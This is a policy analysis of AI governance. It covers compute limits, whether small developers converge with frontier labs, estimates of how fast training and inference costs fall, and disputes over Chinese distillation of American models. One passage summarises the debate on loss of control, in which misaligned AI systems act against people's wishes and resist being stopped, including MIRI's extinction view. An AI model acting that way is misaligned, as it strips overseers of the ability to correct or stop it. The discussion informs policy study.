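The table applies this formula. The floor of 1.7 is the same for both developers, so the table leaves it out.

| Year | Leader's spending | Meek developer's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 | 1.2 |
| 3 | $46,000 | 0.450 | 0.249 | 0.201 | 1.8 |
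| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 | 2.7 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 | 7.2 |

The gap peaks at 0.20 after 3.3 years. By year 10 it has more than halved, even though the leader is spending 340,000 times as much. By then the leader has made nearly all the improvement the formula allows, while the meek developer is still improving. Gundlach and colleagues explain this by saying that predicting human text takes a limited number of abilities, and that larger models add increasingly rare ones.

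The date of the peak depends on when the meek developer could last afford to train a leading model. GPT-2 cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 to train in 2019, so the leaders' advantage over someone with that budget should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s. But with an older estimate of the scaling law's exponent, 0.057 instead of 0.155, the peak comes after about ten years.

The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on this research, concludes that restricting computing power may not be enough and governments may also have to regulate data, algorithms and new research. But Gundlach and colleagues see a "governance window" while the leaders are far ahead, when rules can target a few companies and those companies can learn to make powerful models safe.

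Their evidence that the gap is already closing is thin. They compared the best models overall with the best ones priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (fragments of text), using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. The scores converged quickly, but this comparison reflects the cost of using a model, which has fallen faster than the cost of training one. When they used the number of parameters as a rough proxy for training compute, the gap seemed to stay constant or even widen.

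### Convergence depends on the measure

The last column of the table supports the opposite conclusion. The meek developer's reducible loss is 1.8 times the leader's in year 3 and more than seven times in year 10. If the ratio between their models' mistakes is what matters, the leader's advantage is growing.

The same MIT group takes up this problem in a follow-up paper. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, prove that the two developers always converge on a measure with an upper limit, such as a percentage score. On a measure without a limit, they converge only if performance grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow. (The proof also requires that growth be reasonably regular.)

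Fogelson and colleagues illustrate this with data from METR, which measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Both developers start at GPT-4's level in March 2023. The formula implies that after five years the leader's model succeeds at 87% of four-hour tasks and the meek developer's at 41%. After ten years, both succeed at more than 90% of these tasks, but the leader's model can complete tasks of about 14,000 hours half the time, compared with 67 hours for the meek developer's. They call these figures stylised estimates, not forecasts.

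Whether dangerous abilities converge therefore depends on the danger. Fogelson and colleagues think that some abilities, such as guiding a novice through key steps in making a biological weapon, bring much of their harm once a model passes a fixed threshold. A small developer's model will eventually pass it too, and any further lead held by the best model hardly matters. Other dangers, such as how many targets an attacker can hit and how fast, have no obvious limit. When attackers and defenders compete, a small advantage may also decide who wins.

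For a halt, the delay matters more than the gap in loss, and in this model the delay grows. The meek developer is about a year and a half behind the leader after three years, and almost five years behind after ten. So even if the model is right that the final difference in loss is small, it doesn't show that limits on compute would delay the meek developer only briefly.

The returns to compute may also diminish less than the formula assumes. The formula describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it applies to models that learn from practice or from data they generate themselves. Leaders may keep their best methods secret, or find methods that work only at large scale. Fogelson and colleagues reply that this would delay convergence on limited measures without preventing it, as long as small developers share in some of the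 progress. That is mathematically correct, but convergence could take decades, and governments care a great deal about how long it takes.

### When thresholds count the wrong compute

Compute limits are also weaker if developers can improve models in ways the limits don't count. Caputo (2025) argues in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that most regulation of frontier AI assumes that larger pre-training runs are the main source of new capabilities. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and a US executive order, since revoked, used a threshold of 10^26. American export controls on chips rest on a similar assumption.

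Caputo thought events had undermined it. According to press reports, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest large pre-training runs. Some researchers blamed a shortage of good text. Meanwhile, "reasoning" models were improving by spending more compute on each answer. If pre-training had hit a ceiling, Caputo expected the leading companies to need fewer chips. Chips would then become cheaper, and more companies could reach the same ceiling. Regulators would have to watch many companies, and nobody could predict where the next advance would come from.

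He also described how scale might become important again if leaders used compute to produce better answers, synthetic data or automated research. This looks closer to what happened, since the leaders still stand out in total compute, although pre-training FLOP is now a poorer measure of their advantage.

MIRI's draft partly addresses Caputo's objection by also capping further training of old models, but it doesn't limit how much compute people use to run them. Caputo suggests counting all the compute that goes into a model's development and use, and requiring cloud companies to report unusually heavy use, though he admits this would be more intrusive. He doubts that governments could control algorithmic ideas for long. DeepSeek reproduced the main advance of OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within a few months. If he is right, MIRI's research restrictions would fail, and its training limit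 depends on them to stay up to date.

### Using the delay to adapt

Advocates of adaptation also argue from the fall in costs. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues point out in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. As the number of such organisations grows, rules about what developers may build or release have to cover more people. These rules also block useful applications.

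Bernardi and colleagues therefore look for ways to reduce the harm from a capability that has already spread. Suppose a criminal uses AI to write convincing emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords. The company can make staff contact details harder to find, which Bernardi and colleagues call avoidance. It can also train staff to recognise such emails and limit access to sensitive files, which they call defence. Remedy is their term for limiting the damage if the criminal gets in anyway, for instance by having planted false documents among the real ones. They still consider restrictions necessary and want these measures to complement them.

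Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues more directly against long-term restriction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that restricting chips can limit who builds the largest clusters, but thinks that keeping a given level of capability from terrorists gets harder every year. She asks readers to imagine that a nuclear bomb needed less and less uranium, until inspectors had to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land.

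She proposes instead to treat the time between a capability's appearance at the frontier and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, develop broad-spectrum antivirals, and help power and water companies improve their security. She supports restrictions that lengthen the buffer, such as keeping the newest models private for a while.

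Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on the drawbacks of restriction in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They argue that the public can use models at most a few months behind the frontier, and that governments would have to license models and restrict open weights to enforce a longer delay. Such a system would also rely on a single chokepoint, so it would fail suddenly if a technical breakthrough made training much cheaper, and a society that had neglected its other defences would suffer more.

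Proponents of this view cite computer security as a precedent. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no human could match. These tools helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems.

If a capability spreads within months, restrictions achieve little, but adaptation is also hard because hospitals and power companies have only months to prepare. In June 2026, the intelligence agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that models capable of serious cyberattacks were "months away" from broad availability, according to The Cipher Brief's *When Hackers Get AI Co-Pilots*. The Straits Times' *The war between businesses and hackers enters a perilous new era* describes companies already struggling to fix the flaws that AI tools find, and cites speculation that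 the number of flaws reported each year could rise tenfold to 480,000. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that governments have done little so far to build resilience, which they blame on slow and fragmented policymaking.

So adaptation needs some restriction to give it time. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on open-weight models, likewise treats preparation as a supplement to regulation. A halt could provide much more time if it stopped everyone before they reached a dangerous capability. But it would also remove the warning that Toner's buffer depends on. If leading companies stop advancing while algorithms keep improving, the first to reach the capability may be a developer training in secret, and defenders would have had no frontier model to study beforehand.

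### Which harms adaptation could absorb

The case for adaptation is strongest where attacks are frequent and victims can recover from each one. Most cybercrime is like this, since victims can restore their systems and fix the flaw that let the attacker in. Kapoor and Narayanan still expect a rough transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. An attack that disabled several power grids at once would be much harder to recover from.

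Biological weapons are a harder case. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can still intervene after the attacker has got advice from an AI. Toner agrees that such measures could help, but she accepts that a single successful attack could kill millions of people. She is pessimistic about society's chances if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years.

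The advocates disagree about loss of control, where AI systems act against people's wishes and people can't stop them. Toner explicitly leaves it out of her argument, because people have no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual version, in which people hand over more and more decisions to AI, but they don't claim that the measures they list would work. Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience for catastrophic risks in general. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that drastic interventions based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things worse.

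Supporters of a halt think adaptation fails here. MIRI expects superintelligence to kill everyone, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake. Fogelson and colleagues show that the disagreement depends on whether one misaligned model is enough to cause a catastrophe. If it is, spreading capability among many developers is alarming, but if well-behaved models can jointly contain the bad ones, it may make the world safer.

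## How fast the compute and money needed for a given capability are falling

All three positions depend on how fast costs fall, and published estimates differ widely. Barnett's range is threefold to sixtyfold a year. Most of the examples above used rates near the bottom of this range, so they may greatly understate how fast capabilities spread.

### What the estimates measure

Some of the disagreement is about definitions. "Algorithmic progress" usually includes better training data as well as better algorithms, and researchers use the term for two different rates.

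Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to match something a developer has already done. Researchers can observe it fairly directly if they know models' release dates, test scores and training compute. Frontier progress is the improvement in the largest training runs that comes from better methods alone. It is harder to observe, because measuring it properly would require training a huge model with outdated methods, which would be very expensive. Nobody does this, so researchers train small models with old and new methods and extrapolate.

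Catch-up progress matters more for a halt because it drives the access effect. It may well be the faster of the two rates, because followers know that the result is possible and can use the leaders' models to produce training data. But most published estimates don't separate the two rates cleanly.

### The threefold and sixfold estimates

The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which fitted a statistical model to 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), that study found that the pre-training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a 2.7-fold fall each year, which most people round to three. The estimate leaves out post-training, and the data stop before the first reasoning models.

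*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* covers more recent models and reaches a central estimate of about sixfold. Most tests are useful for only a year or two before the best models score close to 100%, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* first combines 38 of them into a single scale of capability for 179 models. It then assumes that a model's capability, C, depends on its training compute, F, as follows:

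C = k × ln(F) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the developer's methods and data. To estimate k, the paper uses three families of Meta's Llama models. Meta trained the models in each family the same way but with different amounts of compute, so the differences within a family should come from compute alone. The average k is 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To match one year's improvement through compute alone, a developer would need about six times as much compute (e^(0.297/0.168)).

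The result is very sensitive to k, which is estimated from only twelve models. Using the Llama 2 family gives a fourfold annual fall, while using the Llama 3.1 family gives a twentyfold fall. Including the statistical error in each estimate widens the range to between 1 and 50. Ho and colleagues find the Llama 3.1 result suspicious but have no strong reason to exclude it.

Other reasonable methods give different answers from much the same data. Estimating k from all models instead of three families gives an annual fall of only 2.7-fold, while a standard regression of capability on compute and release date gives a 20-fold fall. Developers increased their compute and improved their methods over the same years, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the gains in capability.

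Ho has since reviewed the evidence in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), an essay of personal views for Epoch AI's newsletter. The essay points out another weakness in Ho's earlier work, which assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. That assumption is clearly false, and correcting it could reduce the estimated growth rate by a factor of up to nine.

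### Scher's sixteenfold and sixtyfold estimates

Aaron Scher measures catch-up progress more directly in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). His method has four steps:

1. He takes estimates of training compute from Epoch AI's database and pairs them with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks.
2. He sets a series of target scores (5, 10, 15 and so on). For each target, he finds the first model in the data to reach it, and then every later model that reached it with less compute than any model before.
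3. He plots the compute of these models against their release dates, on a logarithmic scale, and fits a straight line. The slope gives the annual fall in compute for that target.
4. He combines the slopes, either by taking the median or by averaging them with weights that reflect how far he trusts each line.

| Target score | Models on the line | Period | Annual fall in compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
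| 5 | 7 | March 2023 – August 2025 | 16× | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 – April 2024 | 70× | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 11× | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 – July 2025 | 9× | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 – July 2025 | 210× | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 – September 2025 | 17× | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | January – September 2025 | 26× | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | January – September 2025 | 16× | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | February – September 2025 | 30,000× | 8 |
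| 50 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 2× | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 11× | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | August – September 2025 | 6× | 0 |

The median is sixteenfold. The weighted average, which Scher takes on the logarithmic scale, is 57-fold, and he rounds it to sixty.

The sixtyfold figure depends heavily on the line for a score of 45. Without it, the weighted average would be about 25-fold. That line starts with Grok 3, for which xAI used an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with an estimated tenth or so of the compute. Scher acknowledges that nobody made a tenfold improvement in algorithms that week. The drop reflects a difference between two companies, but it is counted as progress over time in the fitted line.

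The lines also aren't independent, because an efficient model with a high score counts towards every lower target too. Five of the twelve lines end on the same day in September 2025. GPT-4 is the first model in the data to reach each of the four lowest targets, but weaker models trained with less compute had probably reached some of them earlier, which would make the starting compute too high and the fall too steep.

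As a check, Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B, used about an eleventh of the training compute, and scored higher. At that rate, the compute needed for a given capability would fall more than fortyfold a year. He picked the pair partly because both models were unusually efficient for their time, so the comparison shows that such a rate is possible but doesn't show that it is typical.

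Scher's forecast for the following year was more cautious than his headline figure. He expected a twentyfold fall, with an 80% chance that the fall would be between twofold and 200-fold.

### Objections to the higher figures

One critic argued that the results depended on a few models that had used compute wastefully, mainly Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1-405B. When Scher repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44-fold but the median stayed at sixteenfold, so the objection has some merit only for the average. The median fell modestly, to thirteenfold, when he used only the most reliable compute estimates.

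The same critic thought that a method whose results range from twofold to 30,000-fold can't be reliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust any single number from it, but replied that most of the results were well above the threefold rate he used to believe in. He added that he should have realized that this rate was too low, because it covered only pre-training.

Two other objections concern the tests. Developers may tune newer models to do well on popular benchmarks, and test questions that circulate online may leak into training data. Either would make a small new model look more capable than it is. Scher accepts both as important limitations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* offers some reassurance about tuning. It compared models' capabilities on benchmarks that AI companies publicise with their capabilities on those the companies ignore. Models did slightly better on the publicised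 ones, by the equivalent of two or three months of progress, and the difference could have been chance.

Reasoning models are a more serious problem for Scher's estimates, which count only training. These models do better on tests because they produce much longer answers, so they need less compute to train but more to run. In his Qwen comparison, the developer made an elevenfold saving in training with the newer model, but that model produced about seven times as much text to complete the tests. He roughly estimates that running the tests cost about $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one, an elevenfold increase.

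Scher replies that this hardly matters for catastrophic risk, because the absolute sums are small. He cites an experiment in which language models wrote working cyberattacks for about $24 each. An attacker who could do serious harm for $24 could also afford $240. The critic accepted this for tasks that today's models can do but thought running costs would matter for harder ones. For a halt, the extra cost matters mainly if the danger is automated AI research, which takes far more computation than helping with a single attack.

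Scher also includes models trained on the outputs of stronger ones, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tries to exclude them from its main estimate. His choice makes more sense for a halt, since followers will use whatever help they can get. The choice may make little difference, because including these models lowers the paper's estimate from sixfold to fivefold.

The two sides were fairly close by the end of the exchange, with the critic forecasting a nearly thirteenfold fall over the next year and Scher a twentyfold fall. Epoch AI's essay gives a similar estimate of about tenfold for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. For catch-up progress, threefold now looks too low and sixtyfold too high.

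### Why better data and larger runs matter

A tenfold annual gain seems too large for algorithms alone to explain. Ho compares GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years later. If algorithms had improved tenfold a year, the newer model's methods would be about a million times as efficient, but the two models have fairly similar designs.

Ho thinks that most of the difference comes from better data, an argument the essay credits to the researcher Beren Millidge. Developers once trained models on nearly raw web text. They now filter it heavily, add text written by other models, and choose material that resembles the tasks they want the model to do. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data and on simulated environments where models practise, and Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of more than $1 billion. Ho isn't sure that data can explain everything, because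 some studies try to exclude synthetic data and still find very fast progress.

If Ho is right, the gains are harder to copy in some ways and easier in others. A researcher who learns of a better algorithm can use it, but a developer has to buy a dataset, build it or get a copy. Problems written and checked by experts are expensive, and companies have good reason to keep them private, so this part of the gain favours rich developers. Text written by a strong model is much cheaper, and anyone with access to the model can collect it, so small developers can share in the gains from data as long as someone gives them access to a better model than their own.

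Gains from data may also be limited to certain skills. If developers choose data to improve mathematics and programming, the cost of training those skills will fall quickly, and benchmarks mostly test the same skills. The cost of a dangerous ability that few developers train for, such as designing a pathogen, might fall much more slowly. None of these estimates measures how fast the cost of such abilities is falling.

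Another part of the measured gain comes from larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared the transformer with the LSTM, the design that preceded it. According to Ho, the transformer was about six times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An innovation like this gives a larger efficiency gain as developers scale up, even if nobody improves it.

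The experiments account for a gain of almost 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or 2.2-fold a year. Tadepalli attributes a factor of 2,700 to innovations whose benefit grows with scale, and only 2.6-fold, or about 9% a year, to the rest. A developer who stuck to small training runs would have gained more than 2.6-fold, because the transformer helps small runs too, but far less than the leading developers did.

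Scale dependence also helps explain why smaller developers struggle to find better algorithms themselves. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* explains that an algorithm whose benefit varies with scale needs tests at many scales, rather than the single test that is enough when the benefit is the same at every scale.

The evidence for this is limited. The largest experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, and the 7,000-fold figure extrapolates from them to runs 100,000 times as large. Scale also can't explain why models kept improving over the past year even though training compute grew little. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation.

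The compute and money needed for a given capability may therefore not keep falling at the past rate if training runs stop growing, because the twentyfold and tenfold figures are for followers who could learn from models that kept improving and runs that kept getting larger.

### Adding cheaper hardware

The price of computation has fallen more steadily. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the increase in computation per dollar at about 1.5-fold a year over six decades, which is close to Epoch's figure of 49% for recent AI chips. As in the ImageNet example, this gain multiplies with the one from algorithms and data:

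Cost after t years = cost today ÷ (algorithmic gain × hardware gain)^t

Suppose a training run costs $100 million today. After three years, cheaper hardware alone would cut this to about $30 million, and a threefold annual gain in algorithmic efficiency alone would cut it to $3.7 million. Together they would cut it to $1.1 million. The table repeats the calculation for the main estimates.

| Annual gain from algorithms and data | Combined with hardware | Cost after 1 year | Cost after 2 years | Cost after 3 years |
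|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1× (only gains that don't depend on scale) | 1.65× | $61 million | $37 million | $22 million |
| 3× (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 4.5× | $22 million | $4.9 million | $1.1 million |
| 6× (*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*) | 9× | $11 million | $1.2 million | $140,000 |
| 10× (Ho's best guess) | 15× | $6.7 million | $440,000 | $30,000 |
| 20× (Scher's forecast) | 30× | $3.3 million | $110,000 | $3,700 |
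| 60× (Scher's weighted average) | 90× | $1.1 million | $12,000 | $140 |

The bottom rows are hard to believe beyond the first year or two. Scher's steepest lines cover less than a year, and no dataset shows a sixtyfold rate lasting three years. If it had lasted that long, a model that cost $100 million to train three years ago would now cost $140.

The table also covers only the final training run, and the savings don't automatically extend to staff, failed experiments or expert-written data. Someone with $30,000 might therefore still be unable to develop a capability whose final run costs that much.

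Inspectors have to think about the number of chips more than their cost. A lower price per chip lets more people buy a cluster of a given size, but it doesn't make the cluster easier to hide. That happens only when faster chips or better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed.

Leading developers also gain from increasing their spending. *From AGI to ASI* multiplies the gains from hardware and algorithms by growth in investment of about 2.5-fold a year. It estimates a "conservative" tenfold annual increase in effective compute, meaning the compute a developer would need to get the same result with the old methods. This figure differs from Ho's tenfold because it measures how fast the largest training runs are improving, not how fast an old capability gets cheaper for someone on a fixed budget.

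### The price of running a model

The price of running a trained model, which is what matters to its users, has also fallen quickly. Estimates of the decline range from a few-fold to a thousandfold a year, mainly because some researchers measure the price per token and others the price per completed task.

Companies that run models for customers charge by the token. Cottier, Snodin and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* that the price per token of the cheapest model to reach a given score fell between tenfold and a thousandfold a year. Scher did a similar calculation and got a median of 37-fold and a weighted average of 82-fold.

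These figures overstate the saving to the user, because newer models use more tokens. If the price of a token falls fortyfold but the new model needs seven times as many tokens to solve the same problem, the cost of solving it falls less than sixfold.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), from the same MIT group that made the meek models argument, corrected for this in *The Price of Progress*. They collected old price lists from the Internet Archive for April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used to complete a benchmark. They estimated that, among the models that offered the best value at the time, the price of a given score fell five- to tenfold a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The result for programming was similar but much less certain, because they had prices for only 19 models.

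Counting tokens is one reason their figure is lower. Another is that their data start later, so they miss the first year or so after ChatGPT, when prices may have fallen unusually fast. They also have nearly ten times as many models per benchmark. Across all models, including poor-value ones, prices fell only about half as fast.

Part of the fall in price is unrelated to efficiency, because a company facing new competitors may accept a smaller profit. To remove this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any hosting company can offer these, so they should sell for close to what they cost to run. After the researchers also removed the effect of cheaper hardware, the remaining fall in price was about threefold a year.

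This figure is similar to the older threefold estimate for training but does not confirm it, because it measures the compute needed to use a model rather than to train one. Developers can trade one kind of compute for the other, as they do with reasoning models, so the two rates could easily differ. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists both estimates, along with a guess of about fourfold by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

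Prices also fall faster for newer capabilities. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Meanwhile, Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on these benchmarks rose between threefold and eighteenfold a year. OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it tested its o3 model at high effort on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. So at first only well-funded users can get much out of a new capability, but it may soon become affordable to others.

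### Whether the rate could speed up

If AI systems took less compute to run, this could also strengthen the feedback loop from AI systems that do AI research, because a developer could run more of them on the same chips. Tadepalli models whether this loop could keep accelerating progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

In the model, this requires AI to take over research tasks quickly enough and efficiency to at least double each time cumulative research effort doubles. Tadepalli pools four estimates, ranging from 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year, and estimates that efficiency in running models improves about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is therefore 1.07, just above the threshold of 1 for the second condition, with an uncertainty range of 0.45 to 2.52.

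Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations, though the paper warns against reading this as a probability. The outcome depended more on the rate of efficiency gains than on all the other inputs combined. Progress kept accelerating in none of the simulations where that rate was in the slowest fifth of its range, and in 85% of those where it was in the fastest fifth. The model leaves out researchers' need for compute to run experiments, which could slow progress a great deal. But if progress did keep accelerating, costs would fall faster every year, and a forecast based on any constant rate would underestimate the decline.

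## Training cheaper models on the outputs of frontier models

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's outputs, helps followers catch up faster than their own research would allow. American officials believe Chinese AI companies depend on it. Some developers who use the technique think the officials exaggerate its importance.

### How distillation works

A language model writes text one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every possible next one. In the original form of distillation, a "student" model learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger "teacher". Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) contrasts these "soft labels" with "hard labels", which are just the text the teacher produced. Outsiders who pay for access to a commercial model generally have to work with the text. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models at the Allen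 Institute for AI, therefore describes today's practice as training on synthetic data in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about outsiders who do this without permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic treat training competing models on their models' outputs as a breach of their terms of service, and Toner (2026) called it a contractual violation in Senate testimony.

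The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's finished answers. The developer writes or collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest. This teaches the student the form of a good answer and how to handle tasks like those in the prompts. It doesn't pass on most of the teacher's knowledge, because even a few billion tokens of answers cover far less than the trillions a model reads in pre-training. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which are distilled versions of larger ones, often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual recall.

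Early attempts to imitate frontier models were disappointing. In 2023, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* reported that increasing a 13-billion-parameter model's imitation data from 25 million to 150 million tokens barely changed its scores on tests of knowledge, programming and school mathematics. The model picked up the frontier model's style and tone, but not its ability to reason.

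Training on reasoning traces works much better. A trace is the text a reasoning model writes while it works through a problem, before it answers. The student's training data then includes intermediate steps, such as checking a result or abandoning a bad approach. DeepSeek used traces from its R1 model to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, and Epoch AI compares the results. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for each token.

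| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | MATH (easier competition problems) | GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

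The largest student came close to R1 on all three tests. The smallest kept most of R1's score on MATH but little more than a third of R1's score on AIME. Its GPQA score was not far above the 25% it could get by guessing. So a small student can do well on an easy test without having much of its teacher's ability.

A developer can also use the stronger model as a grader in reinforcement learning. The student attempts a problem many times, and training reinforces the attempts that score well. A simple program can check the answer to a sum, but some tasks are harder to grade. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that it takes a very capable model to judge whether a large program has been translated into another programming language without breaking any of its features. Even with a strong grader, the student still has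 to produce the attempts. According to Lambert, generating them takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, and another model's attempts can't replace them.

CNAS adds a fourth use, in which the stronger model removes duplicates and errors from training data. Lambert thinks most distillation is fairly mundane work of this kind.

### What American companies and agencies allege

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on outputs from its Claude models. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it made a similar accusation against Alibaba, involving almost 25,000 accounts over about six weeks. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (October 2026), a report from the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank,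 compiles these figures.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 28.8 million | software engineering, long tasks, reasoning as an agent |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming as an agent, use of tools |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | use of tools, programming, data analysis, computer vision |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading other models' answers, politically sensitive questions |

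Anthropic says the companies in its February report went through resellers that controlled large numbers of accounts, because it doesn't sell Claude in China. It used technical records, such as internet addresses and account details, to trace the traffic to those companies, and says other companies had seen some of the same activity. SCSP cautions that nobody has independently verified the counts.

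The American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made broader claims in September in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that the same four companies, along with StepFun and Z.ai, had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and thought the Chinese government probably knew about it.

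Some of the dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, although GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give.

The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic published its safety documentation for Fable 5. That left time to collect data and do some fine-tuning, but not much more. These problems don't refute the general allegation, but they make it harder to trust the agencies' account of how much distillation contributed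 to particular models.

### China's reply

The Chinese government denies the allegations and defends the practice. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce said in July that American threats of sanctions over distillation had no factual or legal basis. The spokesperson added that Chinese models come out very soon after comparable American ones and lead in some capabilities. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) has a translation.

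The ministry also accuses American companies of distilling Chinese models, and at least one has done so. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Thinking Machines used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning its Inkling model. This was legal because Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K2.5. American companies also use each other's outputs. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's outputs to train xAI's models.

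At least some Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which appeared in The Straits Times. In a 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described turning about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to train a Qwen model. Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models. These papers show that the practice is common and fairly open, but not that anyone ran the large covert campaigns that Anthropic describes.

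### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

The best-known evidence that followers can build strong models cheaply is DeepSeek's claim to have trained V3 for about $5.6 million. In its technical report, DeepSeek multiplied roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The total covers the final training run, from pre-training through a short period of post-training. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, as DeepSeek acknowledges, and also the extra training that turned V3 into R1.

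The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it omits the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. They don't explain what they mean by the true cost. If they mean the price of the outputs, the omission is probably small. CNAS cites an Epoch AI estimate that R1's whole fine-tuning dataset came to 6.4 billion tokens. Even if an American model had generated all of them, they would have cost less than $400,000 at $60 per million tokens.

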